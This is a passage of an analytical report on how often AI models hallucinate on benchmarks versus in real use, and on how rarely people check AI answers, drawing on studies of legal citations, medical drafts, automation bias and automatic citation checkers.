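The figure for 200,000 tokens covers only the 11 models that could accept inputs that long. GLM 4.5, which fabricated fewer than 2% of answers at the shortest length, wasn't one of them, so the results at different lengths partly reflect different sets of models. Roig also tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which may handle long documents better.

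### When the right answer is unavailable

A multiple-choice benchmark question usually lists the right answer among its options, but a lawyer looking for a case to support an argument may be looking for one that does not exist.

Demir tested this on the 5,314 passages in the test set of CaseHOLD, a dataset drawn from US court opinions. Each passage cites a case, with its holding (what the case decided) removed, and the model has to choose the missing holding from five options. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and for 1,670 passages replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case.

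When the right holding was missing, the six generative models still chose a wrong one in 38% to 86% of items. The table shows four of these models. The rates for items that included the right holding follow from each model's accuracy and abstention rates.

| Model | Chose a wrong holding when the right one was listed | Chose a wrong holding when the right one was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10% | 38% |
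| GPT-6 Luna | 22% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 24% | 81% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31% | 86% |

By the question-mix formula, Gemini 3.8 Flash would choose a wrong holding 10% of the time if the right one were always available, and 24% of the time if it were missing in half of all searches. A benchmark that always includes the right answer would miss most of the errors in the second case.

The models were mostly cheap ones, and those with a reasoning setting used the lowest level above "none". Stronger models with more time to reason might abstain more often. Offering a list of plausible options also encourages models to pick one, whereas a research tool could keep searching. The 38% to 86% range is therefore good evidence that models handle missing answers badly, but not an estimate of how often lawyers get a wrong case.

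More caution can also lead a model to reject right holdings. Jev, a specialised model that returns a probability for each option, chose a wrong holding in only 30% of the items that had no right one. But it chose "none of these" in 26% of the items that did have one, compared with less than 8% for every generative model.

### The models and settings people use

Using cheap models and low reasoning settings weakens a test of what AI can do at its best, but it is close to how many people use AI. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports safety results at the lowest reasoning settings because most usage is at those settings, and it uses the maximum setting for tests of dangerous capabilities.

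HalluHard shows how much settings matter, because every model got questions from the same set.

| Change | Hallucination rate before | Hallucination rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model: GPT-5-nano to GPT-5 | 85% | 72% |
| Larger model: Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 60% |
| Reasoning turned on: GPT-5.2 | 59% | 54% |
| Search turned on: GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 54% | 38% |
| Search turned on: Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 30% |

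Claude Haiku 4.5 without search hallucinated more than two and a half times as often as Claude Opus 4.5 with search. Someone comparing a free chatbot's answers with the best published score could see a gap that large and wrongly conclude that real questions were harder.

More reasoning doesn't always reduce hallucinations. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46% with no reasoning to 29% at low effort, then rose to 34% at medium and fell to 26% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 45% and 46% at every level. Models that reason more also tend to write longer answers with more claims and references, which gives them more chances to be wrong.

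How much worse a smaller model performs depends on the question. On OpenAI's general health benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna, apparently the default for free users, scored 53 points and the larger GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55. On a version for clinicians, Luna scored 44 and Sol scored 54. These scores measure overall quality rather than hallucination, but they suggest that free users get slightly worse answers than Sol would give on ordinary questions, and that the gap is much larger on difficult ones.

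### Memorised questions and changed wording

Public benchmark questions can end up in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. A model may then recall an answer it couldn't have worked out. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked for signs of this in MMLU, a widely used exam covering 57 subjects. They had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions to describe key people or things indirectly instead of naming them. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.0 points across six models, and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics.

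The evidence for memorisation is weaker than those figures suggest. With about 17 questions per subject, a fall of 19.8 points means three or four more wrong answers per model. The rewritten questions may also be harder, because an indirect description adds a step. GPT-4o's accuracy didn't fall. The average drop of 7.0 points is also inconsistent with the results for the six subjects, which imply an average of over 11. The two averages should be close because the subjects had nearly equal numbers of questions.

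Reddy and Karmakar also report that 72.5% of a larger sample showed signs of memorisation, mainly because models could fill in a hidden word or part of a hidden option. But language models learn to fill in missing words, so many of these successes were probably guesses from context. A web search found closely matching text and the answer for only 13.8% of the questions. Memorisation may inflate scores on old public exams, but, as noted earlier, it doesn't seem to explain the progress on AA-Omniscience.

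Small changes to a task can affect a model's accuracy even if the model has never seen the task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 groups of four closely related prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Those five averaged 86% when a group counted as solved only if a model answered all four prompts correctly four times each.

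Some drop is inevitable when 16 answers in a row must be right. A model with a 97% chance of being right each time would solve only 61% of the groups if its errors were independent. The actual rate was much higher, at 86%, because errors clustered on particular prompts. When a leading model failed in a group, it usually failed on only one of the four prompts, and different models often failed on the same one. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same prompt, although the researchers meant all four to be equally difficult.

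Lowering reasoning effort from high to low also reduced consistency. Gemini 4 Carbon's share of solved groups fell from 81% to 63%, while GPT-6 Astra's fell by only 2.5 percentage points.

The single-try score is still the right estimate for one question of that kind. The stricter score matters to a company that runs similar tasks thousands of times and needs nearly all of them to succeed. These results have limited bearing on factual hallucinations, because 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

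Real questions are also messier than benchmark questions. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) points out that in legal benchmarks, an expert has already selected and ordered the facts. People without a lawyer may bury the important fact in a long story or leave it out. When Lou and Shin added typos or irrelevant sentences to 100 multiple-choice questions, accuracy generally fell, but they tested only three small, older models.

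Missing facts in a question are probably more serious than typos. Lou and Shin cite a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues in which models silently filled in missing details and answered 41% of the time. A model has no need to do this when a benchmark question includes all the relevant facts.

### Benchmarks that are harder than ordinary use

Many test makers choose questions because models fail on them. For *Humanity's First Exam*, each starting question had to make at least one of five models fail at least once in four tries. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 100 research queries: 75 that had produced the most hallucinations in two existing tools, and 25 that had no possible answer. The Princeton drafting prompts also came from known failures. HalluHard is also hard by design, so its 30% for the best model is no more typical of ordinary use than LongFact's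 1%.

A benchmark like this can understate progress as well as exaggerate the error rate. In the earlier hypothetical example, the old model would have an error rate of 10% on a test with only hard questions, and the new one would have an error rate of 8%. That is a 20% reduction, less than the 24% reduction in the deployed product.

GPT-5's reasoning model had an error rate in production between its rates on LongFact and SimpleQA, so ordinary questions were not consistently harder or easier than benchmark questions.

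People also often ask for things that involve few factual claims, such as a joke, a politer email or a shorter version of a paragraph. Jokes in the AuthenHallu conversations had no hallucinations. If half of all answers contain no factual claims, the share of answers with a factual error is half what it would be for factual questions alone. The share of claims that are false doesn't change, because answers without claims add nothing to the count.

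### Where harder questions explain the gap

Harder questions best explain the gap when a benchmark leaves out something common in real use that models handle much worse. This is likely for health conversations with follow-ups, legal research where no suitable case exists, answers based on very long files, and news, where the right answer may have changed since the model was trained.

The explanation that real questions are harder mostly doesn't hold for short factual questions. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience contain harder questions than most people ask, and a product with search can look up many of the answers.

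A developer could measure how much of the gap between benchmark and production error rates comes from the mix of questions. It would sort its production traffic by type of question, run the deployed product on benchmark questions of each type, and weight the resulting error rates by each type's share of the traffic. If the weighted rate came close to the error rate in production, the mix would explain most of the gap. Any large remaining difference would have to come from something else, such as messier wording, longer conversations or different grading. The published results don't include the breakdown by question type needed for this comparison.

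The difficulty of the questions explains little about the fabricated citations in court filings. In the Princeton experiment, results differed greatly between ChatGPT models given the same drafting prompts. Anyone who looked up each case before filing would also have found the ones that didn't exist, however difficult the request.

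## Does greater reliance let more errors through?

Reliance, meaning the use of a model's output without checking it independently, doesn't change how often the model is wrong. But more errors occur as use grows, and more of them go uncaught when people check less. Use has grown fast, and people seem to leave most answers unchecked. Whether they check a smaller share than they did a few years ago is less clear, because each available study measured checking only once.

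### Fewer errors per answer, more in total

The first section split uncaught errors into three factors. If every check succeeds, the formula becomes

uncaught errors = uses × error rate × share unchecked.

Suppose use grows fivefold, the error rate falls by 60%, and the share of outputs that go unchecked rises from 50% to 80%. Uncaught errors then grow by a factor of 5 × 0.4 × 1.6 = 3.2.

The risk of an uncaught error per answer still falls by 36%, since 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64. Someone who asks the same number of questions as before is therefore better off, even though the total number of uncaught errors rises. If people had kept checking half of the answers, the total would have doubled instead of more than tripling. The error rate would have had to fall by 87.5% to keep the total constant despite the extra use and weaker checking.

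The share of outputs that people don't check can't exceed 100%, so it can at most double from 50% and grow by a ninth from 90%. Use has no such limit, so if people already check very little, further growth in the number of uncaught errors must come almost entirely from more use.

### How much people use AI

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and more than 1.2 billion by early December, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item from DoNews that cites Bloomberg. If each person asked as many questions as before, the error rate would have had to fall by a quarter to keep the number of errors level.

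Many of the questions people ask AI systems are serious. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that over 5% of ChatGPT messages are about healthcare and that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about it every day. If one in 100 of those people got an answer with a serious error, that would be 400,000 people a day. There seems to be no comparable figure for legal questions.

The closest figure for factual questions in general comes from an interview with an OpenAI manager. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), an automated summary of the interview, puts ChatGPT's "search-like" queries at about 20% of Google's volume, which would be roughly a trillion a year. OpenAI counts only queries that trigger a web search, so the figure leaves out questions that ChatGPT answers from memory.

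### How often people check

For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Only 39 said they never verified answers, and 14 said they always did. The other 94.7% reported checking sometimes, which could mean anything from one answer in two to one in 200.

Browsing records give a better idea of how often people open the sources an AI answer cites. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a results page had an AI Overview, people clicked a source cited in the overview on about 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits with an overview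 and 16% without.

The 1% figure underestimates how often people checked the overviews. Someone who opened an ordinary result or searched again may have been checking the overview, and the researchers counted clicks on only the first three cited links. They also collected the overviews in April, so some searchers may have seen a different page. But the 26% who ended their session probably checked nothing online, and many of the others were presumably looking for something else rather than checking the overview.

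An experiment helps reconcile the survey with the browsing records by showing how a large share of people can check sometimes while most answers go unchecked. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), 42% of participants who saw citations checked at least one, but they checked citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%.

Asking people to judge accuracy doesn't raise these rates much. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 students evaluate answers from nine AI systems. ChatGPT's references drew the most attention, with a click rate of about 12% and a hover rate of about 22%. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but the students had been told to assess accuracy, so ordinary users would probably check less.

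Having an answer from an AI may discourage people from checking. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment on medical questions in which people with access to AI fact-checked significantly less than those without it and did worse.

### Links and confident wording

A link can make checking an answer seem unnecessary, even though it makes checking easier. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), Li and Aral showed AI search answers on topics such as gun control and vaccines to 4,927 Americans. Adding references increased participants' trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. Invalid or invented links had as large an effect as valid ones.

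People who trusted the answers more spent less time evaluating them. But those who saw references clicked more and spent longer on the answers than those who saw none, so the links prompted some inspection. In *Citations and Trust*, even random citations raised trust, but when people checked those citations, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. This may be partly because people who already doubted an answer were more likely to check it.

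Li and Aral also found that people trusted the same information less when it was labeled as AI-generated than when it appeared as ordinary search results, so the average person doesn't trust AI blindly. Frequent users trusted AI more than other people did, which could mean that experience builds trust or that people who are more trusting use AI more.

Confidence labels had weaker effects. In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues found that labels showing the chatbot's confidence or its sources slightly changed how accurate people thought an answer was. These effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. In earlier interviews, one participant took "very confident" to mean that the chatbot had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. A label read that way would reduce checking even if its designers meant it only as an estimate.

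### Do people check less when a tool is usually right?

The best-known field experiment on this question is Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 résumés, some with AI recommendations of varying quality. According to Collins's *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly. Those with the weaker AI, which was right 75% of the time, were more alert and critical.

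However, checking a better tool less can be sensible. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a worker should spend checking a draft. Let *q* be the chance that the draft contains an error, κ the average number of minutes needed to find it, *R* the minutes needed to repair it, and *c* the minutes lost later if nobody finds it. The chance that an error survives *V* minutes of checking is e^(−*V*/κ).

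One more minute of checking saves, on average, *q* × e^(−*V*/κ) × (*c* − *R*)/κ minutes of later work. The worker should stop when that saving falls to one minute, which happens when

*q* × e^(−*V*/κ) = κ/(*c* − *R*).

The left side is the share of drafts that go out with an error. The right side doesn't contain *q*, so as long as checking is worthwhile, that share is the same however good the model is. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes on average to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with later, so the share is 5/590, or 0.85%.

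| Model's error rate | Best checking time | Share of errors that escape | Drafts sent out with an error | The same, if the worker thinks errors are ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 minutes | 8.5% | 0.85% | 8.5% |
| 2% | 4 minutes | 42% | 0.85% | 2% |
| 0.5% | none | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

As a model improves, a worker who knows its error rate lets through a larger share of its errors but never sends out more flawed drafts. Evidence that people check better tools less therefore does not by itself show that reliance does harm. Reliance does harm when trust grows faster than accuracy. If the error rate falls from 10% to 2% but the worker believes it is 0.2%, the share of drafts sent out with errors rises from 0.85% to 2%.

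Few users could know the error rate this precisely. Lijo calculates that a user would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%. The analysis also assumes that the worker takes into account all 600 minutes later lost to an error. If only 60 of those minutes fell on the worker, it would no longer be worth checking even the AI model with a 10% error rate.

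Lijo tested part of the theory on AI reviewers, which checked figures in AI-written briefs against company filings. When told that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, the reviewers checked seven fewer of each brief's nine figures. They let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when they knew the true rate. This supports the reasoning about false beliefs but is only indirect evidence about people.

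### Are rarer errors harder to catch?

Rare errors might escape partly because people pay less attention when nothing goes wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained a defect with no visible sign. Participants fixed 12 of 24 such defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the failure and the defect. If the attempts were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, so the result is only suggestive. As a model gets better, a larger share of its errors follows long runs of correct answers, when people would be least alert.

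Incentives are another reason. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's argument that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as errors become rarer. Suppose a careful check takes $1 worth of a reviewer's effort and the employer pays a bonus for each error found. To make checking worthwhile, the bonus must be at least $20 when 5% of outputs are wrong and at least $200 when 0.5% are.

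*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on human inspectors, who miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, and argues that more accurate AI could therefore take more effort to verify. The studies described here didn't test this directly by showing people the same AI errors at different frequencies. In most of them, a fifth or more of the material contained planted errors, and many participants still missed the errors, so rarity can't be the main reason in those experiments.

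### How professionals miss errors

Researchers first described automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the system. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy among inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. It fell less among very experienced readers, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

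Doctors also miss errors in AI-written text that they are responsible for reviewing. In a 2025 experiment, 20 primary care doctors received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that at least 13 doctors (65%) missed each error. According to Epocrates, doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, so some doctors must have edited a draft and still left the error in. The simple formula counts those drafts as checked, so it understates how many errors get through.

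Training doesn't reliably solve the problem. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could choose to consult ChatGPT on six fictitious cases. Those who got advice with planted errors scored significantly lower than those who got error-free advice. Doctors were therefore still vulnerable to bad advice after the course, but the trial can't show whether the course helped, because all of them had taken it.

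Lawyers who filed fabricated citations have given two main explanations. In many of the cases Pfefferkorn examined, the lawyer hadn't understood that AI tools could produce inaccurate results. Liu and colleagues document others who told courts they had lacked time to check. Lawyers facing sanctions have a reason to offer excuses, but both explanations are plausible for the solo and small practices that account for most of these cases. The two problems also need different remedies, since a warning can correct the misunderstanding but doesn't address the lack of time.

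Large organisations make the same mistake. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte delivered a report on Australia's welfare compliance system under a government contract worth about A$440,000. The report cited academic works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors after the government had published the report. Deloitte corrected it, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o and agreed to a partial refund. Neither the firm nor the department that commissioned the work had caught the errors. An extra reader adds protection only by checking independently, and a client may reasonably assume that the consultant has already checked.

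### When output grows faster than the time to check it

Suppose a team produces 100 documents a week, 10% of which contain errors, and has time to check 100. If its checks catch every error, no flawed document goes out. AI then raises output to 300 documents a week and lowers the error rate to 5%. The team still checks 100, so 200 go out unchecked, and 10 of those contain errors. The unchecked share has risen from zero to two thirds, even though nobody has become more trusting or less careful.

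The time spent checking outputs also limits how much AI can speed up work. Lijo reanalysed OpenAI's GDPval, a test based on professional tasks, and found that GPT-5 could speed up work by at most 3.6 times if an expert reviewed every output. A team that wants a larger gain has to review faster or leave some outputs unchecked.

Unwanted drafts take time too. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) describes a New York health system that generated a draft for every patient message, including the 80% that received no reply. Its staff used 19.4% of the drafts, which suggests they were far from accepting everything the AI wrote. According to Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, a Dartmouth study of 146,000 patient messages concluded that such drafts often create more editing than they save.

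Checking AI output is most expensive for some of the people who most need to do it. Liu and colleagues report that commercial legal databases can charge up to $100 per query. Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, interviewed 17 people working in public defence in the United States, one of whom couldn't afford a Westlaw subscription. These costs matter because people rely on AI more when its output is harder to check, according to research reviewed in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026).

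### Warnings and better evidence

A warning is useful if it makes people doubt wrong answers more than right ones. In Li and Aral's experiment, highlighting the AI's uncertainty lowered trust even when the display also marked passages where the AI was highly confident. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting uncertain passages made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more correct ones. Such warnings reduce uncaught errors partly by making people doubt the AI's answers in general, which also makes the tool less useful.

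Showing people the evidence has worked better than showing them the AI's opinion of it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters judged factual claims with different kinds of AI help. When they saw only the evidence the AI had found, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on claims the AI judged correctly. On claims the AI got wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, about the same as the 61.5% without help. Displays that included the AI's judgment helped more when that judgment was right but did more harm when it was wrong. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) also links AI-written explanations to poorer error detection.

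In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that listed an agent's assumptions and the requirements of its task. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

People can catch most AI errors in some settings. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers assessed the kind of ruling courts make when one side doesn't respond. They caught most of the AI's wrong recommendations but followed some. The AI alone did better than unassisted people on every legal requirement, and people working with the AI did better than the AI alone on most of them. The task was divided into specific requirements, which may have made mistakes easier to spot than in a long written answer.

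### What an automatic citation checker can do

The AI citation checkers from the Princeton study, described earlier, could reduce the work of checking legal filings. In the table, recall is the share of planted errors found, precision is the share of flags that are correct, and F1 combines the two as the LongFact score does. The last row shows the estimated number of false alarms in a brief with 20 citations, one of them wrong. This estimate assumes that the test excerpts had the same mix of good and bad citations as the full dataset.

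| | GPT-5 with the Princeton tools | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| F1 | 55.0% | 68.8% |
| False alarms in the 20-citation brief | about 8 | about 1 |

GPT-5 is the better choice for a lawyer who would otherwise check nothing. Looking up the eight or nine passages it flags takes less than half as long as looking up all 20 citations and gives about an 84% chance of finding the error. Checking Claude Code's flags takes only about two lookups but misses the error more than a third of the time. But a lawyer who already checks every citation carefully would let more errors through by looking up only the passages that either tool flags. GPT-5 reduces uncaught errors only for people whose own checks would catch fewer than about 84% of errors.

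GPT-5 catches some types of error more reliably than others. It caught 95.2% of altered quotations but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbering. Although the test excerpts were short, with a median of two citations, GPT-5 reached its 30-step limit on 29.5% of them. The longest brief Liu and colleagues collected had over 1,000 citations, so checking a full brief would be slower and possibly less reliable.

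A citation checker also can't flag a case that the brief should have cited but didn't. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that a reviewer can find such omissions only by redoing the research. Someone who treats a clean result as approval of the whole brief may therefore miss an omission that a full review would have caught.

### Court orders and professional rules

Cheong and colleagues report that American judges have issued more than 100 orders on AI, from bans on AI-generated filings to requirements that lawyers disclose its use. A July 2024 opinion from the American Bar Association requires lawyers to verify AI output. Pfefferkorn notes that dozens of cases have entered Charlotin's database since then.

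That doesn't show that the rules failed, because AI use was growing at the same time and there might have been more cases without them. A better test would compare fabrication rates in courts with and without such orders, before and after they took effect. But the orders may not do much. One public defender called them vague and unenforceable because nobody agrees on what counts as generative AI. Another complained that training courses focus on the dangers instead of teaching good practice.

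Rules for lawyers also don't reach people without a lawyer, who account for most of the recorded American cases. Cheaper checking could help both groups. Canada has a free national database of court judgments, CanLII, and one Canadian tribunal said that confirming whether a case exists takes only "a simple search". Liu and colleagues point out that American courts can't assume checking is that simple, because no free service covers every American case.
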